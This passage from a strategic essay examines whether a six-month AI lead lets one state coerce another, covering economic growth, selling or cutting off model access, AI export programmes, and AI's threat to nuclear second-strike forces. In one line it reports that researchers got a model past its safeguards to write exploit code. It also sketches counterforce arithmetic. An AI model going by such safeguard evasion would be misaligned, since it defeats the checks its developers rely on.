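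Britain's rise is weak evidence for a fast takeover, because it took four centuries and left Britain with far less than half of world output. By 1900 other countries had copied its industries. A coalition is a more plausible candidate than a single country, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. But its members might fear that some of them would later form a smaller bloc and exclude the rest in the same way.

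Scarce inputs are another obstacle, because no country can make advanced chips entirely by itself. Supporters of the argument reply that a leader could stop trading and accept a large fall in output, because its rivals' output would fall too and rapid growth would soon make up the loss. This assumes that output would fall about equally on both sides. If the leader lacked one essential material, its chip production might stop while a rival's factories kept working.

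Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy A's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so A's companies could earn far more by selling AI services abroad than by keeping them at home. Foreign factories would then build many of the new robots and learn how they work. To prevent this, A's government would have to ban many profitable sales and guard new products closely.

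B could use its own AI, which is only six months behind A's, to reverse-engineer A's products. Whether B could copy them fast enough to keep up depends on how much A's models improve in six months. A country without advanced AI may be unable to keep up, because its human engineers would have to copy products as fast as superintelligent designers create them.

A country that outgrew the rest might then make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. The largest is solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth.

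### From output to leverage

Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage does not by itself let the leader force others to obey. A government has to turn extra income into something another government wants or fears.

A could spend some of the extra output on weapons. Suppose its economy produces $30 trillion a year and it spends 3.5 per cent of that on defence. The 0.9 per cent gain from a six-month lead would add $270 billion to output and, at that rate, about $9.5 billion to the defence budget, less than the price of one of America's newest aircraft carriers. A could spend a larger share of the gain on arms, but it would still need years to turn the money into ships or aircraft.

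State A could also spend the money on aid. The United States proposed the Marshall Plan in June 1947, approved it in April 1948 and gave Western Europe about $13 billion over the next four years. The plan strengthened America's allies but did not persuade the Soviet Union to give up territory. State A might use aid to gain the use of a port near the disputed island, which would make a blockade easier.

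Sanctions can begin within days, and they hurt more when the country imposing them has a large market or supplies something essential. But a state under severe economic pressure may decide to fight before its supplies run out. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, cut off those exports. Japan's leaders would not withdraw from China to get the oil back, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor.

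Control of a single product can matter more than the size of an economy. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the example of the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make advanced chips. Japan makes about 90 per cent of two groups of materials used in chips. China dominates the mining and processing of rare earths, and its controls on exporting them give it leverage over the United States, even though American companies lead in frontier AI.

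Such control can last much longer than six months. The United States began offering incentives for the Taiwanese company TSMC to build chip factories in Arizona in 2020, but it expects to have only about 28 per cent of the world's leading-edge chip manufacturing by 2032. If A used its model to invent a material that B's factories needed, A would first have to sell B enough of the material to make B depend on it. A threat to stop supplies would then give B a strong reason to develop a substitute, and B's AI might already be good enough to help.

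The economic route is therefore too slow to win the island during A's original six-month lead. If the lead compounds, A may keep its advantage after B matches A's first model, but even the fastest simulated runs took about three years to reach a 100-fold gap. Smaller gaps would appear sooner and might give A some leverage. But B could see them in A's trade and electricity use, and would have time to restrict supplies or look for allies.

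## Selling access to frontier AI

State A can make other countries depend on it without inventing a new material, because most of them already want its best AI model. Selling access brings in money immediately, but it also gives every customer, including any in State B, much of the capability that makes up A's lead.

### What a customer gets

AI laboratories usually sell frontier AI as an online service. The customer sends a request, and the seller runs the model on its own computers and sends back the answer. For writing software or analysing documents, this is nearly as good as owning the model.

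The seller keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the model learns in training, so the customer needs the seller for every answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, retrain it and strip out its safeguards.

Buyers also risk losing access to the models they rely on. In June 2026 OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 and several other models on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Versions that customers had adapted to their own work were to stop on the same day. GPT-5 would then have been on sale for 16 months, a short time for an army or a hospital that tests software for a year before using it. Google reroutes requests for two of its older models to newer ones, so a customer's program keeps running but may give different answers.

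Sellers also withhold some functions from most customers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 blocks or diverts sensitive questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Only vetted government cyber defenders and research partners get Mythos 5, according to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Anthropic was stricter in April, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through a security initiative called Project Glasswing (Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September but limited its full cyber functions to a small group of testers (Axios).

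### Who keeps the value

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and users got nearly all the rest. If AI follows this pattern, users will gain about $98 for every $2 that A's laboratory earns. Nearly all the benefit would then go to the country where the users live, so selling access to users in B would enrich A's rival far more than A.

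The estimate is an average over half a century and includes what users gained from imitations, so it is a poor guide to one seller's share in its first few months. Price evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 was more capable and had the same output price, $10 per million tokens (fragments of text), but its input price was 60 per cent higher. The recommended replacement for the cheaper GPT-5 mini had four times the input price.

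Customers can also train their own model on the answers they collect from another company's model, which is called distillation. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had done this with OpenAI's output, and OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing the same, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Neither case shows how much time the copying saved. Customers can copy only what the model will answer, so distilling a model that refuses to plan cyberattacks transfers little of its ability to plan them.

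B also has reason to be careful with A's service because A can see how customers use it. B's factories might use A's model to schedule deliveries, but its generals would be reckless to send war plans to A's computers. Selling access therefore probably spreads civilian capability faster than military capability.

### Cutting off a customer

Two cases from 2026 show what a seller can gain and lose by withdrawing access. The first involves Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which Musk runs, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI used a change-of-ownership clause to end its contract with Cursor, effective 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that Musk's companies had broken its terms before. Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it had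 until November, but it would get no new ones. Withholding new models is milder than cutting off access completely, but it does more harm with each release the customer misses.

Cursor could have survived either sanction. A Cursor co-founder quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Programmers could also pay OpenAI directly and connect their own accounts, although, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), autocomplete and several other features would not work that way.

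OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting access. On 2 December it agreed to supply the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, with the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). In return it got stronger protections on how its models and their outputs are used. The threat may have helped OpenAI win those terms, but the companies disclosed no financial details, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), and OpenAI partly credited technical progress by both teams.

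The second case is the June ban on foreign use of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It came three days after their launch, after Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans (John, *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls*, 2026). When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after an 18-day ban, subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it for one week, and then had to use credits (The News International, *Fable 5 returns*, 2026).

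Customers kept access to Anthropic's older models, which limited the damage. But foreign buyers learned that another country's government could interrupt their service overnight, even if the company objected. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the pause raised the issue of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion British investment in AI chips. If A cuts customers off for minor reasons, fewer will depend on it when it wants something important.

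### An internal model four months ahead

Suppose A's laboratory uses each new model privately for four months before selling it. B's own models are still six months behind A's. State C, the neutral democracy that lets B's navy use its ports, has no frontier laboratory. If C could not buy from A, it would run an open-weight model that is also six months behind A's.

In the software case, B would normally get a model equal to A's in month 6 and act in month 7. If A sells access to its model, B can use it in month 4 and act in month 5, so A's window shrinks from six months to four. The window shrinks only for work that the service permits and B is willing to risk sending to A. For a cyberattack on A, B must still wait for its own model, so A keeps the full six months unless distillation helps B finish sooner. If distillation saved B one month, the window would be five months.

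A's laboratory keeps a private four-month lead over all its customers, which it can use in its own research. At the rate of progress that AISI measured on cyber tasks, the laboratory's internal model could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as those the model it sells can handle. A also keeps the restricted functions and can end the service.

Ending the service would do little harm to C. The best model available to C would be six months behind A's instead of four, and C is unlikely to close its ports to B's navy to avoid a two-month delay.

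loss to the buyer = age of its best alternative − the seller's delay

| A's delay before selling (months) | A's private lead over C (months) | C's loss if A cuts it off (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |

The two right-hand columns always add up to six, because a longer delay makes A's model easier to replace. A should sell early if it wants leverage over C and late if it wants a private advantage. The table leaves out the cost of switching, which could easily matter more than two months of progress if C's tax office and hospitals have built their systems around A's model.

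### What the seller can choose

Delay is only one of the seller's options. The table compares it with the others, and with publishing the weights.

| Option | Revenue | A's advantage over others | Buyers' dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the best model to everyone | Highest at first | Almost none in permitted uses | High while no other service is as good |
| Delay release by four months | Lower, especially if a competitor sells first | Up to four months in permitted uses | Lower, because alternatives are closer |
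| Sell a weaker or restricted version | Close to the full amount if few buyers need the missing functions | Large in the missing functions | High for ordinary work |
| Sell only to allies | Loses rival and neutral markets | Kept over rivals, mostly given up to allies | High among allies, low elsewhere |
| Publish the weights | Little from the model itself | None in the published model | Low, because nobody can withdraw it |

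A restricted version looks like the best compromise for A when it can separate the dangerous functions from the useful ones, though the separation is never complete. A model that repairs software well has to be good at finding flaws, and the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one. Delay is hard to sustain if A has several laboratories at about the same level, because each will fear that another will release first and take its customers. A's government might have to order them all to wait.

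Selling only to allies requires A to know who the final user is. An allied company could resell access, and a data centre in a friendly country could rent its computers to B.

### Competing for other countries' custom

The United States tries to sell widely while excluding China. President Trump's executive order on AI exports aims for worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models, according to CyberScoop. The resulting programme promotes complete packages, which groups of companies assemble. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a package must cover five layers:

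- chips, servers and other hardware
- data systems
- AI models
- security
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or defence

Normally at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value must be American, and Americans must own at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model. The rules exclude members from "countries of concern". In exceptional cases, they let a foreign company provide the hardware or the model for its home market. That exception might reassure a buyer who worries about dependence, but it also reduces American control somewhat.

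The government chose the first 33 groups on 16 November. They came from 78 applications and are led by 19 companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. They get help with export licences, finance and introductions, but still have to find customers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had argued in June that the programme should serve as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Whether countries that were leaning towards Chinese suppliers change their minds is a better test of that than the number of approved packages.

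On the same day, the Commerce Department introduced licences for chip exports to foreign data centres that might provide large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries. *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the rules now also cover Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rules address the renting of computers by these companies only if officials can find out who the renters are.

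Hardware creates a different kind of dependence from an online service. Later in November the United States agreed to allow exports to Qatar of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). A data centre takes years to replace, and Qatar will want American parts and newer chips. But the chips it already has would keep working after a dispute, and could run another supplier's model.

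Chinese companies often supply that other model, because many of them publish their models' weights. After publishing, a company can't raise the price, see what users ask or take the model back, but more people use its models. Programmers learn to build on them, which may lead those programmers to buy Chinese cloud services or chips. New users also get answers that reflect the company's choices about sensitive topics.

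Open weights also reduce American leverage, even over countries that never use them. Suppose C gets access to A's models after a four-month delay, and its best alternative without B's open-weight models would be 12 months behind A's best model. A cutoff by A would cost C eight months of progress. If B publishes models that are only six months behind, the loss falls to two months. The American programme treats such models as a serious threat, and its rules bar any package that contains an open-weight model from a Chinese developer.

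B's influence through open weights is also limited. C can keep a downloaded model for ever, but it will become outdated, so B must keep publishing good models to maintain that influence. A can download them too. If B ever pulled ahead, it would have to choose between publishing its best models, which would give away its lead, and withholding them, which would disappoint the users it had won.

### How buyers limit dependence

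A buyer's cheapest protection is being able to switch suppliers. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) advises developers to keep the model's name in a single setting, so that changing supplier means editing one line. The buyer must also test the second model in advance, since two models can respond differently to the same instructions. A long contractual notice period helps in a commercial dispute like Cursor's, but not against a government order that takes effect the same evening.

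Building a domestic alternative is much harder. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that European AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and found that Europe hosted only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. It warns that Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that rapid progress in AI will frustrate countries' hopes of acting independently.

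Their pessimism is justified if autonomy means matching the leader, but C needs less than that to resist a threat. It could keep an open-weight model running on its own computers for its power grid, hospitals and ministries, and buy A's best model for everything else. C would pay for some computing power that it rarely used, and its essential services would run on a model six months old. A could still make C's companies less productive by ending the service, but it could not shut down C's government.

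## Nuclear deterrents as a limit on coercion

State C can weaken a threat to cut off its AI by keeping an older model running. State B's nuclear weapons give it much stronger protection against State A. As long as enough of them would survive an attack, A risks losing its own cities if it pushes B too hard over the island.

### Why the stakes can matter more than strength

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment set out the standard view in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. When two states can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, the one that cares more about the outcome of a dispute will run a higher risk of nuclear war, so it can win even with a weaker economy and army. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are roughly a thousand times the size of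 North Korea's. Neither advantage gives the United States much influence on matters that Russia or North Korea considers vital.

B does not have to threaten a deliberate, suicidal attack. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a state can instead take steps that make an unwanted war more likely, such as sending missile launchers out onto the roads, and wait for the other side to lose its nerve. Roughly, a state should give way once the risk of war exceeds this limit:

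highest acceptable risk = value of the prize ÷ cost of a nuclear war

Suppose a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad for either state as losing the island would be for A, and B values the island five times as much as A does. A would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 1 per cent, and B up to about 5 per cent. If B's actions raise the risk to 2 per cent, A should back down, however good its drones are.

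The same calculation shows why some strategists want nuclear superiority. If A could destroy half of B's weapons and so halve its own losses, A would accept a 2 per cent risk. To outlast B, A would have to cut its losses by more than four-fifths.

Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear superiority has helped states coerce others. *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examined about 200 military threats since 1918 that demanded a change in an opponent's behaviour. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time, compared with about a third for threats by other states. By contrast, Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) looked at about 20 crises between nuclear states and found that the side with more warheads got what it wanted more than half of the time, and the side with fewer did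 so much less often.

The two studies measure different outcomes. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether a demand worked, and include demands on countries without nuclear weapons. Kroenig asks which states came out of a crisis satisfied, including those that only wanted to keep what they had. His sample is small, and the side with more warheads was often stronger in other ways. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits either reading. The United States had many times more warheads, and the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, but the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence is more relevant to A, because A wants B to hand over something B already holds.

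A could escape the contest of nerve if it could stop B from retaliating. Lalwani and Winter-Levy distinguish three ways to do this: destroy B's nuclear forces before B can use them (a counterforce strike), cut the links that carry the order to launch, or intercept the missiles that survive.

### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest forces to destroy because they are hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, but the ocean is noisy. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. AI could help find them by combining data from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, which can sometimes detect the wake a submarine leaves on the surface.

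According to CSBA's *Is America’s Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, American forces trailed Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments from the early 1960s to the late 1970s. American submarines were quieter, and Soviet ones had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans could count the Soviet missile submarines and knew exactly where they were.

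This window began to close in the mid-1970s, after a spy ring led by John Walker had shown the Soviet Union how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. The Soviets then obtained the technology to make them quieter. The case should worry B, because it shows that a state can be vulnerable for years without knowing it. But in Winter-Levy's view, the United States was never able to disarm the Soviet Union, even when it tracked the submarines well.

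Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China. Part of his argument is mathematical. A patrol can find a stationary submarine for certain by sweeping the whole area once, but a moving one may slip into water that the patrol has already covered. If T is the time a single sweep takes and t is the time spent searching, then

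chance of detection = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If one sweep takes 10 days, A needs about 30 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding the submarine and 46 days for a 99 per cent chance, but no length of search raises the chance to 100 per cent.

False alarms are a problem here too, because sonar software has to check thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint sound is a submarine. After finding a submarine, A has to keep following it. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the pursuer must manoeuvre constantly and be faster and quieter than its target. Most underwater drones lack the endurance for this.

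B can improve its odds by keeping its submarines near its own coast, as Russia and China do, and laying sensors on the seabed. If these sensors are three times as likely in any hour to find A's submarine as A's submarine is to find B's, B will detect A's submarine first three times out of four. B's submarine can also lead a pursuer within range of the sensors. Clark and Walton, of the Hudson Institute, warn that such networks, backed by aircraft and mines, could stop American submarines from tracking Russian ones.

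Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years, because the technology used to find them does even more to protect them. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reaches a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually. However, an article from City St George’s, a London university, suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. Stefanick and Sanchez examined the problem in more detail, but their forecasts assume that research continues at a roughly normal pace. B's safety also depends on how quiet its submarines are.

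### Mobile launchers and silos

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a rival has plenty of pictures from which to train a model. But a launcher can move between the last sighting and the arrival of a missile, so A would have to attack every place it might have reached:

warheads needed = (launcher's speed × time since sighting ÷ distance at which a warhead destroys it)²

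If a launcher drives at 60 km/h and a warhead can destroy it from up to 3 kilometres away, A needs about 11 warheads if they land ten minutes after A last saw the launcher, and about 100 if they land after 30 minutes. Roads limit where the launcher can go, which helps A. But if B's launchers drive twice as fast, A needs four times as many warheads. B can also hide them in tunnels, hang nets over roads and build decoys, none of which requires advanced AI. In a war, B might shoot down some of A's satellites and move its launchers while A can't see them.

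Silos, by contrast, are in locations A already knows. The difficulty for an attacker has been accuracy, because only a near-direct hit destroys a hardened silo. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that better American weapons were ending the age of mutual assured destruction, and that they still held this view 17 years later. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* reports that a secret American study in 1983 had already suggested that the new MX missile might, on generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

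Even accurate warheads would leave a few silos intact. If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, firing two at each silo raises the chance to 96 per cent, so about 4 silos in every 100 survive. Firing three at each leaves about one. B can build more silos and leave some empty, or fire its missiles as soon as its sensors detect an attack, a policy known as *launch on warning*.

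### Command links and missile defence

A might block B's launch order rather than attack the weapons themselves. AI that finds software flaws could help A enter B's command networks. Lalwani and Winter-Levy find this area the hardest to assess. But these networks are probably among B's best protected. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. A also cannot test its malicious software on the real network, because B might mistake the test for the start of an attack.

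Even a completely successful cyber attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that can pass on launch authority if its leaders are dead. A cyber attack would therefore be most useful for delaying B while A searched for the remaining weapons.

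Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. Interceptors have less than 30 minutes to find and hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could predict the warheads' paths and help distinguish them from decoys, but B will hide how its decoys behave and might stage misleading tests to corrupt the data A learns from. B could also avoid the defence by smuggling in a small bomb or using a nuclear-powered torpedo such as Poseidon, which Russia is developing.

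According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead, and their failures were independent, the chance of stopping any one warhead would be about 96 per cent. But the 44 interceptors would cover only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be 63 per cent.

### How close to perfect an attack must be

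Suppose B has eight missile submarines, each carrying 100 warheads, and A has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine. The chance of destroying all eight is 0.95 to the power of eight, or 66 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance against each, it rises to 92 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all eight, A would need about a 99.9 per cent chance against each.

If one submarine escaped and fired all its warheads, a defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would stop them all only 37 per cent of the time. The table combines the chances of escape and interception and ignores B's other forces.

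| Chance of destroying each submarine | Missile defence | Chance that no warhead lands | Average number that land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 66% | 40 |
| 95% | Stops 99% | 77% | 0.4 |
| 99% | None | 92% | 8 |
| 99% | Stops 99% | 95% | 0.08 |

An excellent defence greatly reduces the average damage to A but does little to improve its chance of avoiding every hit. The central question in a long dispute over nuclear policy is how much that reduction matters. Supporters of mutual assured destruction think it hardly matters, because even a few explosions would be so terrible. Supporters of *damage limitation*, which has long been American government policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also think a state's threats are more believable if it can limit the damage it would suffer, which is close to Kroenig's argument. A would probably not risk even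 one city for a disputed island, though it might in a war for its own survival.

These calculations assume that each failure is independent of the others, which is unlikely. All the attacks on submarines might rely on the same tracking method, and all the interceptors on the same software.

| Assumption | Chance that all eight submarines are destroyed | Chance that all eight survive |
|---|---|---|
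| 95% each, failures independent | 66% | Almost none |
| 95% each, all succeed or fail together | 95% | 5% |
| 99% each if tracking works, 5% chance that it fails completely | 88% | 5% |

Shared failures can make both complete success and complete disaster more likely. The same is true of interceptors. If failures are independent, a defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 100 warheads will almost never let more than four through, but if one new decoy fools every interceptor, all 100 may arrive. A could not find out beforehand whether failures would be independent or shared, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's whole nuclear force.

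### The case that cheap engineering could break deterrence

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) accepts that a disarming attack is impractical today but argues that the main obstacle is expense. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, integration and office work that makes military hardware costly, so a country with a large lead could build several enormous systems at once. He lists six things an attacker must achieve to disarm its opponent.

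| Requirement | What the leader might use |
|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Missiles fired from submarines on low paths, which cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, and cyber attacks that confuse warning systems |
| Destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites to find them, underwater drones to follow them |
| Destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy silos | Fast and very accurate missiles |
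| Stop surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear weapons | Small, accurate warheads that might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions |

The taboo matters because leaders have been reluctant to kill millions of civilians even when they might have gained from it. The claim about small warheads draws on Lieber and Press's 2017 finding that modern missiles are much more precise than Cold War missiles.

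His economic argument concerns the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on a weapon. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio favours the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the advantage shifts to the defender. The lagging country could add missiles, but each would cost it more than the leader would spend to stop it.

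Pimpale supports this with the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They devote 28 to 48 per cent of their spending to research and development, 21 to 22 per cent to administration and sales, and the rest to making and launching things. He also gives the example of a star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing. It can cost over $100,000, although its parts may be worth only a few thousand.

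In the longer essay, Pimpale estimates that a country could achieve a breakout two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead, with about 100,000 interceptors in space. According to the essay, the most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons. The attacker would then need to search only for the few submarines at sea. It could destroy nearly everything else in under ten minutes, while the rival's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a reply.

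### Whether the case survives a reaction

Pimpale's article predicts savings of about tenfold, but cutting an interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000 would take a hundredfold reduction. After a tenfold reduction, the interceptor would still cost as much as the missile. If AI did all the research, administration and sales at Rocket Lab and Firefly for free, their costs would fall by only half to two-thirds. AI could also replace some of the engineers involved in manufacturing, and mass production would help, so a tenfold saving is possible. A hundredfold saving would probably require cheap robots or much cheaper materials too.

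Decoys could restore the old ratio even at $100,000 per interceptor. Suppose each of B's missiles carries one warhead and ten decoys that cost $10,000 each. B pays $1.1 million per missile, including the decoys. If A cannot distinguish the decoys from the warhead, it needs 11 interceptors, which also cost $1.1 million.

Interceptors in orbit could avoid this problem by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any decoys. But the interceptors keep moving, so only a few are near the launch site at any moment. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. If that is right, a constellation of 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer of a faster type. It would have a better chance of stopping them all if the first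 strike had left B with only a handful.

A missile that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes might reach some silos before their owner can fire, but China's silo field near Hami is more than 2,000 kilometres from any coast. B would also have reason to send out its launchers and submarines during a dispute over the island, so A could not count on finding them in their garrisons and ports. The small warheads that make an attack politically easier also destroy a smaller area, so A would need to know each launcher's position more precisely.

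The most serious difficulty is that B could react while A is still building its defence. Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme, would take three years to build on the government's optimistic estimate, and B would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit. If B noticed the first launches in month 6 and needed 18 months to add decoys and missiles, its counter would be ready in month 24, the earliest date in Pimpale's range for A to finish. By the earlier timing calculation, A would have no window even if it finished then. B also has a larger industrial base and would gain the same cheap engineering six months after A.

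Pimpale replies that the leader can respond to each countermeasure faster than the lagging side can invent the next one. This is plausible if the lead is several years or the rival has no advanced AI of its own. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore judges that American AI could probably not overcome China's deterrent, but that Russia's would gradually lose its value and those of smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome. On this view, a deterrent mainly gives a country time, which helps only if the country can improve its own AI and weapons in the meantime.

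A sudden improvement in software would be harder to counter because B might not see it. Winter-Levy points out that a state could, without building anything visible, get much better at analysing the pictures and signals it already collects. A could therefore gain a brief opportunity to strike B's launchers without B having any warning. But A would still need to find B's submarines, and its president would have to risk losing several cities if an AI system's untested assessment was wrong. American leaders were unwilling to attack the Soviet Union even when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

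### What a stronger state can still do

A secure deterrent protects B's survival much better than it protects an outlying island. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a nuclear power, and Britain took them back with ships and soldiers rather than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have not even protected the bombers that carry them. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts that Ukrainian drones struck Russian strategic bombers in June 2025, although Moscow had long insisted that such an attack could provoke a nuclear response.

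Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect a country that leads in AI to win more proxy wars, in which nuclear powers fight through or over third countries. America's nuclear weapons did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's survival. Goldstein and Salib think the United States would likewise struggle to threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its influence elsewhere.

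A could therefore try to take the island quickly with conventional forces and stay away from B's mainland. B would then have to decide whether to start a nuclear crisis over something it had already lost. Its leaders might do so if they see the island as part of the homeland. If they see it as a useful outpost, they would probably fight back with conventional weapons, and the result would depend on each side's drones, ships and factories.

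A could also make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war. It might first insist on inspecting ships near the island, then on a ban on missiles there, then on joint control. It could combine these demands with cyber attacks that B could not trace with certainty. This is dangerous because A cannot know in advance which demand will be too much. B's leaders may not know either, because their response could depend on domestic politics or wounded pride.

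A should also avoid endangering B's nuclear forces by accident. Missile submarines and attack submarines share the same waters, so a conventional campaign against B's attack submarines could also threaten its missile submarines. B might then think A was preparing a nuclear strike when A wanted only the island.

### The effect of fear on alert levels

Governments may react to AI long before it threatens their nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks that countries take with these weapons. Pimpale expects worried states to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. B could make these changes within months, while A was still designing its satellites.

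Many measures that protect a deterrent also make accidents more likely. If B lets junior commanders launch, A gains less by killing B's leaders, but more people can start a nuclear war by mistake. Goldstein and Salib warn that more countries might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless somebody keeps stopping them. The Modern War Institute reports that North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch automatically and immediately if an attack endangered its nuclear command system.

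Time to check a warning can be vital. In November 1979, a training exercise that had got onto American warning computers by mistake appeared to show a massive Soviet attack. Officers had a few minutes to look directly at the radar and satellite data, which showed no attack. If the missiles could have arrived in ten minutes and the policy had been to fire first, the officers might not have had time to check.

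Even a small yearly risk of accidental launch adds up. Suppose the risk is 0.1 per cent a year under B's normal posture and 0.5 per cent on higher alert. Over 20 years, the higher alert would raise the chance of at least one accidental launch from about 2 per cent to almost 10 per cent. These figures are only illustrative. Because A's cities would be the likely target, A's lead could make A less safe even if A never planned to attack B's nuclear forces. B might still go on higher alert because of what A might soon be able to do.

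## Disabling or delaying a rival's AI programme

State B has some reason to worry about what State A will do next, because A could spend part of its six months on making the lead longer. If A delays B's AI programme by d months, and B's retaliation delays A's programme by r months, then

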